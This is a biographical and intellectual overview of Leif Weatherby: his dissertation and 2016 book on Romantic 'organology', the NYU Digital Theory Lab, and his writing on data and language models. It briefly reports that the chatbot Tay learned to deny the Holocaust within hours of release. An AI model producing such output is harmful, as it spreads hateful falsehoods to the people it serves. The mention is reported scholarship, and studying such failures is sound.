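# Leif Weatherby: from German Romanticism to the Digital Theory Lab and language models

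## Education, posts at NYU and the ideas behind the work

Leif Weatherby is associate professor of German at New York University (NYU) and directs the Digital Theory Lab, a humanities research group on digital technology and artificial intelligence that started in fall 2018. Weatherby's first book, *Transplanting the Metaphysical Organ* (2016), is about German Romanticism, a movement of writers and philosophers around 1800. *Language Machines* (2025) offers a theory of large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

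In *Reckoning with the Mindless Speech of AI*, an episode of the podcast Robots for the Rest of Us, the host talks to Weatherby, a Germanist, about neural networks. The host was frustrated that most news and conversation about AI treats it as some sort of person, and wanted another way to talk about it. Weatherby draws on literary theorists to explain language, whereas other commentators turn to ethicists and philosophers of mind. He also draws on scholars of politics and economics to explain how companies use AI on markets and workers.

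Weatherby's own explanation, in Write On! Radio's *Leif Weatherby* (2025), starts in 2019, when OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, published sample output from its model GPT-2. Given a prompt about scientists who had found unicorns in the Andes, GPT-2 continued it as a science news report, with descriptions of the animals and quotations from researchers. It got some details wrong, such as giving the unicorns four horns, but the form struck Weatherby. Earlier programs had managed a paragraph at best, while this one had reproduced a whole kind of writing with its conventions. He called it "a genre machine". Literary scholars work with genre routinely, and Weatherby suggests that people from computer science or linguistics may have been less ready for the jump. He gave this account in hindsight, with a book to promote. Still, the lab was already running when GPT-2 appeared, so the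 interest in computing did not begin with chatbots.

### Degrees and posts

According to NYU's faculty list, Weatherby earned a B.A. from Wesleyan in 2007 (the list does not give the major) and a Ph.D. from the University of Pennsylvania in 2012. The doctorate was in comparative literature and literary theory, a field that Weatherby said on the radio includes movies, global literature and more or less any human culture.

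Weatherby's dissertation, *Metaphysical Organs from Leibniz to Marx*, draws heavily on German philosophy. Pennsylvania's record gives a copyright date of 2014, two years after the degree, and lists seven subjects: German Idealism, metaphysics, philosophy, Romanticism, German literature, English language and literature, and the history of science. Catriona MacLeod supervised the work, which follows the Romantics' attempt to find or make an "organ", a kind of instrument, for metaphysics. Almost all the thinkers it discusses are German, including Leibniz, Kant, Herder, Goethe and Marx.

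The thesis's subject headings can't show how systematic Weatherby's philosophical training was, because they don't cover coursework. Weatherby does name German Idealism as a specialty, and says that an interest in the history of science came early. In an interview with Robin Manley for the blog of the *Journal of the History of Ideas*, Weatherby said that the kinship between structuralism and the thought of Hegel and Marx never came up in Weatherby's training in literary theory. That kinship is now a large part of Weatherby's argument about AI.

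Weatherby was an assistant and then associate professor of German at NYU. NYU's list doesn't include the year of arrival or promotion. Romantic Circles' *Leif Weatherby*, an undated author note, lists Weatherby as an assistant professor and mentions the first book, so the promotion came in 2016 or later. The undated notes in The Hedgehog Review's *Leif Weatherby* and The Daily Beast's *Leif Weatherby* list the rank as associate professor. The Daily Beast note must predate *Language Machines*, since it describes a book about language and AI as still in progress.

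Weatherby also holds two administrative posts. Digital Theory H-Lab, the lab's own page, lists Weatherby as director, and Write On! Radio adds that Weatherby was the founding director. NYU's *People* page for digital humanities, the use of computing in humanistic research, lists Weatherby as Director of Digital Humanities, with the lab as Weatherby's project. The page is undated and does not say when Weatherby took the post. Weatherby also taught a course in spring 2025 at another university, which the radio interview does not name.

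*The Bots Are Plotting a Revolution, and It's All Very Cringe*, a post on Writing, Rhetoric, and AI, a class blog at Eastern Michigan University, still described Weatherby as director of the Digital Theory Lab in February 2026. None of these sources mentions a later change of position.

### The ideas in the background

German Romanticism was a literary and philosophical movement of the 1790s and early 1800s. Its early circle gathered in the small university town of Jena around the critics Friedrich and August Wilhelm Schlegel. It included the poet Friedrich von Hardenberg, who wrote under the name Novalis and earned his living as an official in the salt mines. These writers refused to separate poetry, philosophy and natural science. They liked the fragment as a form, and Novalis planned an encyclopedia that would connect all the sciences. Weatherby also counts the poet Friedrich Hölderlin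 and the philosopher Friedrich Schelling as Romantics, though literary histories often treat Hölderlin separately and histories of philosophy tend to class Schelling as an Idealist. Weatherby said on the radio that the Romantics were thinking about technology before it came to surround daily life.

German Idealism is the philosophy that runs from Immanuel Kant to G.W.F. Hegel and examines how the mind's concepts shape what people can know. Kant was answering David Hume, who had argued that we only ever experience one event following another, never a necessity that ties them together. Kant replied that the mind supplies this tie by ordering sensation in space and time and under concepts such as cause, and that without this ordering there would be no experience at all. A statement like "every event has a cause" can therefore tell us something about the world without resting on observation.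 Kant called such statements "synthetic a priori". But on his account we can know things only as they appear under our concepts, not as they are apart from them. The later Idealists tried to close this gap between thought and being, and Weatherby's dissertation presents the Romantic "organ" as another attempt. Hegel's method, dialectic, was to press a concept until it contradicted itself, then work through the contradiction to reach a richer concept. Idealism and Romanticism were closely connected, and Hegel, Hölderlin and Schelling were roommates as students in Tübingen.

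Cybernetics was the mid-twentieth-century science of control and communication in machines and living things. Its central idea was feedback. A thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with a target and turns the heating on or off, and cyberneticians looked for the same loop in muscles, brains and societies. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts showed that a network of simplified nerve cells, each of which either fires or stays silent, can carry out operations of logic. Today's neural networks descend from that model. Weatherby told Manley that cyberneticians were trying to combine symbols with learning or, in older terms, rationalism with empiricism. He said Kant had faced the same problem, and that the cyberneticians, most of whom had a fairly deep classical education, went back to him for help. On this account, McCulloch, Norbert Wiener, Gregory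 Bateson and Margaret Mead all belong to the later history of German Idealism. Weatherby offered this as a brief sketch of an argument, which he expects to differ a little from existing histories such as Lydia Liu's and Bernard Geoghegan's.

Structuralism is the theory, begun by the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, that a sign gets its value from its relations to all the other signs in a system. For Saussure, a sign has two sides, a sound pattern (the signifier) and a concept (the signified). He rejected the everyday view that words are labels for things. French *mouton* covers both the animal and the meat, while English uses *sheep* for one and *mutton* for the other. *Sheep* and *mouton* can refer to the same animal, but they differ in value because English also has *mutton*. The system therefore comes before reference, so Saussure studied a language as it stands at one moment, its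 "synchronic" state, apart from its history. Later structuralists extended the method, including the linguist Roman Jakobson, who attended some of the Macy conferences where cyberneticians met, and the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss. Weatherby regards structuralism as dialectical. A word's value depends on its place among all words much as, in Marx, a commodity's value depends on its place among all commodities, and the idea goes back to Tübingen in the 1790s. Manley pointed out that many leading structuralists believed they were getting away from Hegel and Marx. Weatherby blames much of that impression on the post-structuralists, the generation that followed and wrote the history. This explains structuralism's reputation better than it explains Lévi-Strauss's own rejection of Marxism, for which Weatherby has to appeal to the French politics of the 1950s.

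A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Given a sequence of tokens, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training compares this forecast with the token that actually follows. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one in two and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. The training program adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the error and repeats the process over trillions of tokens. In July 2025 Weatherby put the figure at six to ten trillion for the leading models. To write, the model draws a token from its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.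 Further training makes it answer like a partner in conversation. Weatherby stresses that engineers achieved this by no longer trying to guess how language works and instead letting the network score how relevant each piece of text is to the rest. Some of the results resemble Saussure's account of language. In 2013 Google engineers found that they could take the numbers for "king", subtract "man", add "woman" and get "queen", a result that depends on relations among words and not on reference to actual monarchs. Weatherby draws a second parallel from the fact that a model does not keep training while people talk to it. Each query therefore samples a fixed slice of recent written language, which is close to what Saussure meant by a synchronic state. Neither parallel settles whether relations among words are enough for meaning, and Weatherby disagrees on that point with linguists such as Emily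 Bender, who holds that language needs a speaker's intent.

### Main publications

- 2012: *Metaphysical Organs from Leibniz to Marx* (dissertation)
- 2016: *Transplanting the Metaphysical Organ: German Romanticism between Leibniz and Marx*
- 2018: *Posthumanism in the Age of Humanism* (editor, with Edgar Landgraf and Gabriel Trop)
- 2025: *Language Machines: Cultural AI and the End of Remainder Humanism*
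- 2026: "Are A.I. Bots Plotting a Revolution on Moltbook?" (opinion essay in *The New York Times*)

The year of the edited volume comes from a contributor's list of publications, Florida State University's *Christian Weber*. *Language and Image Minus Cognition* (2025), a notice on the blog Progressive Geographies, dates *Language Machines* to June 2025. The Hedgehog Review lists two other essays by volume but not year, "Digital Metaphysics" (volume 20) and "Data and the Task of the Humanities" (volume 22). Romantic Circles has an undated essay on the storyteller E.T.A. Hoffmann, "Police Psychology". When Manley's interview appeared, Weatherby was working on a separate book about cybernetics and German Idealism, and he had a forthcoming essay on "digital dialectics", written with Matthew Handelman.

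## The 2016 book on Romanticism, Leibniz and Marx

*Transplanting the Metaphysical Organ* is a history of the German word *Organ* and of a philosophy that Weatherby thinks a few writers built from it in the 1790s. The word could mean a body part, an instrument or (from the Greek *organon*) a tool of thought. Weatherby argues that Hölderlin, Schelling and Novalis deliberately merged these meanings because they wanted a tool for knowing the world that could also change it. He calls this project Romantic organology.

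### From dissertation to book

Most of the book's argument was already in Weatherby's 2012 dissertation, *Metaphysical Organs from Leibniz to Marx*. The committee included MacLeod, who supervised, Simon Richter from German, Paul Guyer from philosophy and Warren Breckman from history. Weatherby spent the last year of the work at Humboldt University in Berlin on a Fulbright grant. The dissertation has one chapter on Leibniz, Kant and Herder, one each on Hölderlin, Schelling and Novalis, a fifth on Goethe and Hegel, and an eighteen-page epilogue on Marx.

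Fordham University Press published the 472-page book on 1 March 2016. Weatherby expanded the dissertation's prehistory from one chapter to three and added a chapter on the philosophy of nature after Schelling. He kept some of the dissertation's wording unchanged.

Four scholars reviewed the book. Elizabeth Millán (2016), a philosopher at DePaul University, reviewed it warmly for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, but had several specific reservations. Christine Lehleiter (2018) reviewed it for *Monatshefte*, a journal of German studies. Treena Balds, writing for the British Society for Literature and Science, praised the research but found the book long-winded because it works through so many old debates. Dorin Smith, in a review titled *Paradigm for a Romantic Metaphorology*, called it "a deeply impressive work of scholarship" but complained that it had more typographical errors than any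 recent book from a major publisher that Smith could recall.

### The word before 1800

In Greek an *organon* is a tool. Weatherby draws from Aristotle a general definition of an organon as something with the potential to bring about a particular kind of effect. A flint can make fire, and is an organon when someone uses it to do so. Aristotle thought that human craft imitates nature, so the definition covered both craft and nature. It also fits the senses. An eye takes in the form of a tree without the wood, as wax takes the shape of a signet ring without the gold.

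Aristotle held that the mind cannot have an organ, because it must be able to think anything and an organ would tie it to one field, as the eye is tied to the visible. Yet he also compared the soul to the hand, the "tool of tools". Later scholars named his writings on logic the *Organon*, and the word, which means "tool", came to cover the rules of reasoning as well. On Weatherby's account, the Romantics looked for the organ for the mind that Aristotle had ruled out.

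English and French had settled on the word "organ" for a functioning body part well before German did. The German translation of the physiologist Albrecht von Haller's textbook, which he oversaw in 1770, used *Werkzeuge* (tools) of sensation for the sense organs. Naturalists of the time were arguing over whether an embryo unfolds from a tiny ready-made model (preformation) or takes shape gradually out of unorganised matter (epigenesis), and they hardly used the German word *Organ* even though the debate was about how organs originate.

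Philosophers used the word "organ" more freely. Leibniz, who wrote in French and believed in preformation, described a world made of organs at every level, and he applied the term to souls as well as bodies. Kant spent the 1760s looking for an organon for metaphysics, a tool that would produce new knowledge of reality by reason alone. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* he gave that up and offered a "canon", rules for using the understanding correctly within experience. Johann Gottfried Herder, Kant's former student, instead pictured a cosmos of living forces, each working through its organs, and extended the word by analogy to the mind and to language. Kant objected that no analogy could fill the gap between what merely happens and what must be so. In Weatherby's account, the Romantics adopted Herder's picture of the world but shared Kant's worry about method.

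Weatherby says in the introduction that the book pays more attention to Kant, especially the first *Critique*, than is usual in studies of Romanticism. Millán replies that philosophers who work on the early Romantics do this routinely, and names Jane Kneller and Manfred Frank. She is right about the general claim, but Weatherby can defend his narrower use of Kant's contrast between organon and canon to explain why the next generation cared so much about the word "organ".

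The biological sense of "organ" took hold in the 1790s. In 1795 the physician Johann Christian Reil defined organs through the formation and structure of living bodies, and counted even simple fibres among them. Alexander von Humboldt, the anatomist Samuel Thomas Soemmerring and others used the word too, until it was, in Weatherby's phrase, "on everyone's lips". Weatherby relies on a 1971 study by Jörg Henning Wolf for the medical side of this history, but faults it for leaving out Herder. The date is approximate, since the word's meaning was still unsettled in the next century. Weatherby quotes Campe's dictionary of foreign words, which discusses a writer who had called the ether a *Mittelorgan*. The 1801 edition suggested replacing the term with a German word for a means of producing an effect, and the 1813 edition with one for something that stands in between. This uncertainty fits Weatherby's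 larger argument, since the Romantics needed a word whose meaning was still partly open.

### What the Romantics wanted from it

Weatherby defines a literal organ as both a location and a set of rules. An eye, for example, is tissue in a particular place, and its rules let it register light and colour but not sound. He argues that the Romantics extended this definition to thinking. If thought has organs, its rules exist somewhere in the world, for instance in a poem or a science, and this was how the Romantics hoped to join thought to being. Organs also develop, which was supposed to be how speculation turned into politics. If the things that carry the rules of thought have a history, and people make some of them, then people can make them differently and so change what they are able to know and do.

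Friedrich Schlegel nearly asked outright for such a thing in his *Dialogue on Poetry*. One speaker has long carried within him the ideal of a new realism, but has not communicated it because he is still looking for its organ, which he expects to find only in poetry. Weatherby reverses the emphasis of the usual reading of such passages, which is that the Romantics turned philosophy into art. If a poem is an organ of knowledge, then literature has become a working part of reality, and its beauty is secondary.

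Millán notes that Weatherby calls the usual reading "ubiquitous" without saying who holds it. A note in the dissertation at least partly answers this by quoting Charles Larmore, according to whom Hölderlin saw the limits of philosophy as a reason to trust poetry more. That is close to the view Weatherby attacks, though the claim that poetry does better than philosophy is somewhat weaker than the claim that everything becomes art.

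Weatherby takes his method from the German philosopher Hans Blumenberg, whose "metaphorology" studied metaphors that concepts cannot replace in thought. Blumenberg also argued that after belief in Aristotle's complete and ordered cosmos collapsed, people no longer had to think of making as imitation, and metaphor took the place of metaphysics. Weatherby accepts the method but disputes this last step, arguing that the Romantics answered the collapse with a new metaphysics. He makes a similar complaint against Michel Foucault, who described how knowledge split around 1800 into separate disciplines such as biology and economics. Foucault's history has no place for the Romantics, although Weatherby reads them as responding to that split.

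Millán found the word "organology" "clumsy" and thought it added no clarity. The best argument for it is that the obvious alternative, "organicism", already stands for the idea that the universe is like a living thing, and Weatherby wants a word that also suggests a tool. But readers then have to remember which sense of "organ" is meant, and Smith found the distinctions among the senses generally vague and in a few places close to inconsistent. Weatherby can answer that the Romantics wanted the ambiguity, but Smith's complaint still holds because a historian of that ambiguity has to say which meaning a given sentence uses.

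### Hölderlin's tragedy

Hölderlin came across the word "organ" in Soemmerring's book of 1796, which located the organ of the soul in the fluid of the brain. He was struggling with a problem from Kant and his successor Johann Gottlieb Fichte. Judging separates the thinker from the thing being thought about, but Hölderlin believed that the two belong to a unity, which he called being, and that no judgement can state this unity without breaking it. Only "intellectual intuition", a direct knowledge of the whole, could grasp it, and Kant had denied that human beings have this. Weatherby argues that Hölderlin looked for a finite means to this knowledge, an organ of intellectual intuition, and found it in tragedy.

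Earlier writers had already treated tragedy as a kind of tool. Moses Mendelssohn wanted it to show audiences a perfection they could admire. Gotthold Ephraim Lessing answered that people can know the goal without knowing how to reach it, and that tragedy should enlarge the capacity for pity. Weatherby calls Lessing's idea a moral technology but does not claim that Hölderlin knew Lessing's passage.

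Hölderlin's own attempt, *The Death of Empedocles*, exists in three unfinished versions. Empedocles was a Greek philosopher in the Sicilian city of Agrigentum who, according to legend, threw himself into Mount Etna. In the play he has declared himself the god of nature, and the people adore him. The priests and politicians fear for the city's order and drive him out. In an essay he wrote alongside the play, Hölderlin opposes the "organic", which has organisation and limits, to the "aorgic", the unlimited and unorganised, toward which Empedocles is heading.

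The first version opens in Empedocles' garden while he is away. Panthea, a politician's daughter whom he has cured of an illness, tells her friend Delia about him. She would like to sit at his feet for hours and look up into his sky until her senses lost their way. Delia worries that Panthea means to share whatever happens to him. Panthea answers that she is not him and that his ruin cannot be hers. She calls it an eternal mystery that we cannot find what we are and seek, while what we do find is not what we are. She has thought about him in every way she can, and even understanding him would not help. She says that to be him is life, and that the rest of us are only the dream of it.

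In Weatherby's reading, Empedocles, who feels at one with all of nature, stands for intellectual intuition. Panthea, who has an ordinary, limited mind, tries to reach the same knowledge by thinking about him. She gets only a picture of him, and her lines show that no picture is adequate. The spectators are in her position, since they too watch Empedocles from outside. The play cannot give them absolute knowledge, but it can make them feel the contradiction between that knowledge and their own limited means. Weatherby calls the tragedy an organ in this sense.

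Weatherby bases his move to politics on the third version of the play. It breaks off with a sketch for a chorus, headed "New World", in which the sky hangs over people like a bronze vault and the singers ask when the flood will come to end the drought. Weatherby takes this as a hint, though "barely" one, that the audience should help produce a new order of things. He also compares Hölderlin with Friedrich Schiller, who called the ancient chorus a natural organ and thought the confidant of French drama a poor substitute. Hölderlin gets his effect from this kind of sympathetic bystander. He could not have been replying to Schiller's essay, which came out in 1803, after he had stopped work on the play.

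Weatherby's reading explains why Hölderlin opens the play with two people who understand so little. It also relies on a good deal from outside the play. Panthea's lines do not contain the word "organ", so Weatherby has to take it from the theoretical essays, and it is unclear whether "New World" was a stage direction or a note. Millán admires the chapter but does not fully accept a claim that moves so quickly from tragedy to the orders of being to radical politics. Weatherby's best defence is that the book describes the result with a qualifier, as "a theoretical or spectral Jacobinism", which is a much smaller claim than that Hölderlin had a political programme. The conflict in Agrigentum is also political from the start, however one reads the chorus.

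### Schelling and Novalis

Schelling wanted to close the gap between mind and nature. In the *System of Transcendental Idealism* (1800), he called art the only true and eternal organon of philosophy. He argued that an artist works deliberately, but the finished work holds more than the artist consciously put there, so it unites conscious and unconscious activity. He believed the same union lay at the root of both mind and nature, and that a work of art could display it as an object, which philosophy could not. Weatherby stresses that because people can make works of art, this gives them a way to intervene in how knowledge comes about.

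Weatherby approaches the bodily organ through electricity. British scientists debated in the 1770s whether the torpedo fish had electric organs, and Luigi Galvani's experiments revived the question in the 1790s. In his writings on nature, Schelling treated organs as the places where opposed forces meet. Weatherby finds a comparable "electric organ" in Schelling's account of the mind, one that contains a real contradiction. The link to theology comes later, where the rational will meets a ground that is not rational, a subject of Schelling's 1809 essay on freedom. BSLS quotes Weatherby on a "theological organ" at this point. Smith thought the Schelling chapter excelled because Schelling's wide interests let Weatherby address changes across the whole period.

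Weatherby suggests that Humboldt turned "The Rhodian Genius", his 1795 tale about life force, into a scientific programme. Millán corrects this, pointing out that the programme was already well established by then. Weatherby's own dissertation supports her, since it cites physiological aphorisms that Humboldt published in 1793. The argument about Schelling still holds, because it requires only that Humboldt took part in the debate.

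Novalis took the idea of the organ furthest. In the *Allgemeines Brouillon*, his notes for an encyclopedia, he writes that people have always tried to accomplish something through philosophy and looked in it for an all-capable organ. His word for "all-capable", *allvermögend*, contains *Vermögen*, Kant's term for a faculty of the mind. Weatherby takes the entry as a sign that Novalis was replacing Kant's fixed faculties with organs that can develop and that people can use. In another note, Novalis describes the active use of the organs as magical thinking, and willing as thinking with power. People move their hands by willing it, and he hoped for a comparable power over the rest of nature and over history. He even ranked philosophers as organs, with Kant as the lower and Fichte as the higher.

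If anything can become an organ, the word no longer distinguishes organs from other things. One answer, drawn from Aristotle's flint, is that a thing counts as an organ only in relation to a field in which it makes something actual. A science could then be an organ for one purpose and only material for another. Novalis left notes but no finished system, so Weatherby has to reconstruct the doctrine. Smith found the chapter too narrowly focused on the technical significance of the encyclopedia.

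Weatherby also describes how the project ended. Followers of Schelling such as Lorenz Oken and Joseph Görres took the biological organ, by then a familiar idea, and mapped it onto the whole universe, keeping the picture of a living cosmos but losing the sense of the organ as a tool. In the *Phenomenology of Spirit*, Hegel then criticised the "organ" as a preoccupation of reason that merely observes.

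### Goethe and Marx

Goethe used the word *Organ* for the parts of plants as early as 1790. In Weatherby's account, he tested its older meanings only much later, after Hegel accused him of doing science without any means. This indirect exchange in the 1820s led Goethe to a revised organology, in which a community of scientists gently alters the categories through which people see nature. Weatherby finds something similar in Hegel's remarks on Goethe's poem *Hermann and Dorothea*. Hegel approved of the innkeeper serving his guests local Rhine wine, because coffee and sugar, which appear in a rival poem, would have connected the household to world trade. Weatherby reads the poem as depicting a household remaking its world during the French Revolution, and he thinks Hegel noticed more of this than he realized.

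Millán wonders why Goethe comes under "After Organology" when he seems to have been shaping the conversation all along. The date of the 1790 essay partly supports her. Weatherby's defence is that although Goethe used the word "organ" earlier, he deliberately exploited its double meaning only late in life.

The connection with Marx is looser still. In the manuscripts of 1844 he writes that the formation of the five senses is the work of all previous history. He argues that private property narrows what people perceive, and that communism would free the senses and create "social organs", forms of shared activity. In *Capital* (1867) he divides a machine into a motor, a transmission and the tools that do the work. Once a factory links its machines together, the tools are organs of each machine and the machines are organs of one enormous mechanism, which Marx calls a monster. In a footnote he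 compares this with the work of Charles Darwin, who had drawn attention to the organs of plants and animals as instruments of production, and asks whether the productive organs of human society deserve a history too. He adds that such a history should be easier to write because human beings made it. Weatherby finds the Romantic hope in that remark, since people may be able to change what they have made.

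Weatherby acknowledges that Goethe and Marx inherited the project "indirectly". In Marx's case it came through the Young Hegelians, radical followers of Hegel who wanted philosophy to intervene in history. The evidence is a shared word and a shared problem, and no document shows Marx taking the idea from Novalis or Hölderlin. Ludwig Feuerbach, whom Marx certainly read, also wrote of the senses as organs, as Weatherby says in a note, and the footnote in *Capital* mentions Darwin and Giambattista Vico but no Romantic. Weatherby's own history of the word also weakens the case, because *Organ* had been ordinary German for about seventy years by 1867, so Marx's use of it proves much less than Hölderlin's does. The claim that the two treat tools similarly is easier to defend than the claim that Marx inherited the idea.

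Reviewers disagreed about whether this chapter belongs in the book. Millán found it promising but thought it was the start of another study. Smith considered it the chapter most likely to find readers outside Romantic studies, and the only place where the book convincingly links metaphysics and politics. Elsewhere, Smith argues, Weatherby moves too easily from the claim that the Romantics built open-ended systems to the claim that they had a positive politics. Weatherby's answer in the book is that his subject is "metapolitics", the conditions that make political change thinkable, but this concedes most of Smith's point.

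Smith also asks why a long book about tools around 1800 never discusses slavery. Aristotle calls a slave an *empsychon organon*, a living tool, in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, so the limits Weatherby set in his dissertation do not justify the omission. There he left aside the actor's voice and the party newspaper, both of which German also called an *Organ*.

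## The Digital Theory Lab and its research on data and neural networks

The Digital Theory Lab opened in fall 2018, two years after *Transplanting the Metaphysical Organ* was published. It was the first of ten groups funded by the Bennett-Polonsky Humanities Labs, an NYU programme that brought scholars from several departments together around a theme. The other groups worked on subjects such as war, migration records and consent. Members of the Digital Theory Lab set out to explain what digital technology is and how it affects culture, and from 2020 they focused on neural networks. "Indexical AI", Weatherby's most detailed work on AI from before ChatGPT, is an article that grew out of the lab's meetings.

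### Leadership and members

Weatherby is the lab's founding and current director. NYU Digital Humanities' event notice *NYU DH + AI Seminar* (2024) lists the lab's leaders as Weatherby "and formerly Zach Coble", the head of digital scholarship services at NYU's library, but gives no dates or title for Coble. The programme's membership lists never show Coble as director, and the spring 2021 list places Coble under administrators. Coble probably ran the lab with Weatherby for a time.

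Joseph Lemelin, a postdoctoral researcher at NYU's Center for Data Science, was interim director in 2020–21. According to the Bennett-Polonsky Humanities Labs' *Spring 2020 Program Summary* (2020), Lemelin was to convene the lab in its third year. The public record contains no reason for the change. Weatherby stayed on as a member. Lemelin later became an assistant professor of philosophy at Stony Brook.

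In spring 2020 the lab had eleven members, five of them doctoral students. They came from German, English, comparative literature, media studies, data science, the library and the New School, another New York university. The lab's page now lists twenty people, including scholars at King's College London, Sussex, Bonn and the University of Southern Denmark. Many of the affiliates abroad joined during the pandemic, when the meetings moved to Zoom.

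The group mostly reads together. In spring 2022, for example, members read nearly everything Alan Turing wrote on computable numbers and artificial intelligence. They also discuss each other's drafts, and three doctoral students brought their dissertation proposals to the lab in spring 2021. David Bering-Porter, a media scholar at the New School, says the "communal close reading" has improved his teaching.

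The lab's stated hope was a real dialogue between the humanities and the technical disciplines. Its link to data science depended heavily on Lemelin, and nobody on the current list has a post in a computer science department. Technical people came mainly as guests. In fall 2021, they included the physicist David Deutsch and a Google researcher who spoke on machine learning, according to Bennett-Polonsky Humanities Labs' *Fall 2021 Program Summary* (2021).

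### Money

The lab spent a one-year grant over three years. It had money left after the first year, largely because members needed fewer course releases (payments that free a professor from teaching a class) than expected. The grant programme let the lab spend the rest in the second year, then granted a "no-cost extension" (more time but no more money) for the third. By the end, the lab was paying for guest speakers, help with the website and a subscription to online programming courses.

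The Digital Theory Lab warned in Bennett-Polonsky Humanities Labs' *Spring 2021 Program Summary* (2021) that its ability to keep going was "in question". It belonged to no single department, which made it hard to secure a budget, administrative help or even rooms. Members had applied that winter to the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS) and the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), and more applications followed.

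| Application | Project | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| ACLS and NEH, winter 2021 | "The Library as Artificial Intelligence", with NYU's libraries | No public result; by fall 2021 the lab had no programme funding and was writing new proposals |
| NEH, 2022 | "Digital Foundations Reader", an annotated edition of founding documents of computing | No public result |
| NYU seed fund, 2022 | Study of language models, to prepare larger bids | Awarded by spring 2023 |
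| NYU Global Opportunity Grant, 2022 | Summer school in Prague | Awarded |

The first bids very likely failed, since the lab was looking for money again a few months later. It survived because reading groups and Zoom calls cost little. Bennett-Polonsky Humanities Labs' *Spring 2023 Program Summary* (2023) records that the programme also gave it funds reallocated from elsewhere in the scheme in 2023. The seed grant was meant to help members apply to the NEH and the National Science Foundation for work on language models. The public record does not give the results of those applications either.

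Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council funded a "Creative AI" project led by Mercedes Bunz of King's College London. Weatherby took part, and the project's official partners included the lab, London's Serpentine Gallery and the New Museum in New York.

### From Simondon to language models

In fall 2019 the lab met as a graduate seminar on cybernetics and the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon. Simondon argued in 1958 that technical objects develop in their own way and that culture was wrong to treat them as mere tools. In an early engine, for example, each part does one job, while in a later one the same metal fins can both cool the cylinder and strengthen it. Members saw the seminar as groundwork for studying deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, which they took up in spring 2020.

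The lab's next shift, to language models, was more gradual. According to Bennett-Polonsky Humanities Labs' *Fall 2022 Program Summary* (2022), members spent that semester on connectionism, the body of philosophy, neuroscience and AI research behind neural networks, and were beginning to look at language models. In March 2023 they hosted the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles and the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, two prominent interpreters of connectionism. By then language models were the lab's main subject, and it made them the theme of its second summer school, held in Prague from 13 to 16 June 2023. The lab had held the first in London in 2019 with King's College.

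According to the Bennett-Polonsky Humanities Labs' *Spring 2022 Program Summary* (2022), the lab held a symposium that spring called "What Is Digital Theory?" A day-long seminar on interpretation in the age of AI followed in September 2023. At an online event in March 2024, Weatherby spoke on transformers as "large literary machines", and three other members gave talks on digital zombies, on systems that combine text and images, and on genre in neural networks. The clearest product of the later years is the 2025 book *Digital Theory*, which takes up the symposium's question. The lab's list of activities has no event that can be dated to 2025 or 2026.

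### McCulloch, data and Blumenberg

Weatherby was writing about neural networks before the lab existed. His 2017 essay in the arts magazine Cabinet is about Warren McCulloch's interest in Marxism. McCulloch complained that Soviet thinkers had condemned cybernetics as "bourgeois, idealistic metaphysics" because they refused to consider that machines could think. In reply, he traced Marxist theories of knowledge back to debates in German Idealism and related them to his own neural nets.

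*Digital Metaphysics* (Weatherby, 2018) describes a talk McCulloch gave at a meeting of brain scientists in 1948. McCulloch told them that physicists claim to study only bodies. If asked to include themselves in their account, physicists can either refuse and remain physicists or agree and become metaphysicians. McCulloch thought there was no choice but to agree, and he wanted an "experimental epistemology" that would study knowledge by studying the nervous system. He told the audience that Kant's synthetic a priori was the theme of all their physiological psychology.

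This is better evidence of a German inheritance than Weatherby had for Marx and the Romantics, since McCulloch used Kant's vocabulary and knew where it came from. It doesn't show that the mathematics of neural nets depended on Kant. Weatherby also had a practical purpose. According to the summary in The Hedgehog Review, which published the essay, people could now use the speculative energy of the early digital era for maintenance and politics instead of "innovation or disruption".

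Two essays from 2020 were about data. Nan Z. Da, a literary scholar, had argued that when researchers apply statistics to literature, their sound findings tend to be obvious and their surprising ones unsound. Weatherby replied in *Critical Response I. Prolegomena to a Theory of Data* (2020), pointing out that Da had singled out computational literary studies from a much wider field, which includes the history of media and the digitisation of texts. This is a fair point about scope, but it doesn't answer Da's statistical objections. The lab had invited Da to a colloquium that spring, but it was postponed because of the pandemic.

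"Data and the Task of the Humanities" concerns data in society at large. In it, Weatherby writes that we have "automated the society of clues to act on its own divinations". The wording recalls the historian Carlo Ginzburg, who described how hunters, doctors and detectives reason from small traces to a hidden cause. On this view, a data system draws similar inferences from the traces people leave, but it also acts on them, with effects well beyond the person who left the traces.

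Weatherby also returned to Hans Blumenberg, whose study of metaphor had shaped the 2016 book, in "Intermittent Legitimacy: Hans Blumenberg and Artificial Intelligence", published in *New German Critique* in February 2022. The title echoes Blumenberg's *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age*, which defends modernity against the charge that it is only disguised theology. In "Indexical AI", Weatherby cites the essay in connection with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who drew on Martin Heidegger in the 1960s to attack the AI of the time.

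### "Surplus Data"

The lab's largest joint publication was "Surplus Data", a winter 2022 special issue of the journal *Critical Inquiry* that Weatherby edited with Orit Halpern, Patrick Jagoda and Jeffrey West Kirkwood. In the introduction, Halpern, Jagoda and colleagues (2022) argue that there is now so much data that a change in quantity has become a change in quality. They disagree with Chris Anderson, the editor of *Wired*, who claimed in 2008 that huge data sets would make scientific theory unnecessary because correlations would be enough. They reply that theory "has faked its own death many times".

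The articles describe the change more specifically. In *Data as Symbolic Form* (2022), Bering-Porter argues that data is a way of representing reality, and that people who want to turn everything into data mistake it for reality. He develops the point through W.E.B. Du Bois's charts and unpublished fiction. Matthew Handelman, a Germanist at Michigan State, studied Tay, a chatbot that learned to deny the Holocaust within hours of its release. Kirkwood wrote on the economics of cryptocurrencies.

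### "Indexical AI"

Weatherby wrote his article in the issue, "Indexical AI", with Brian Justie, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Los Angeles. It examines what kind of sign a neural network produces. Justie (2023) states in the dissertation *The Nonmachinables*, which contains a version of the article, that the two shared the research, writing and editing equally.

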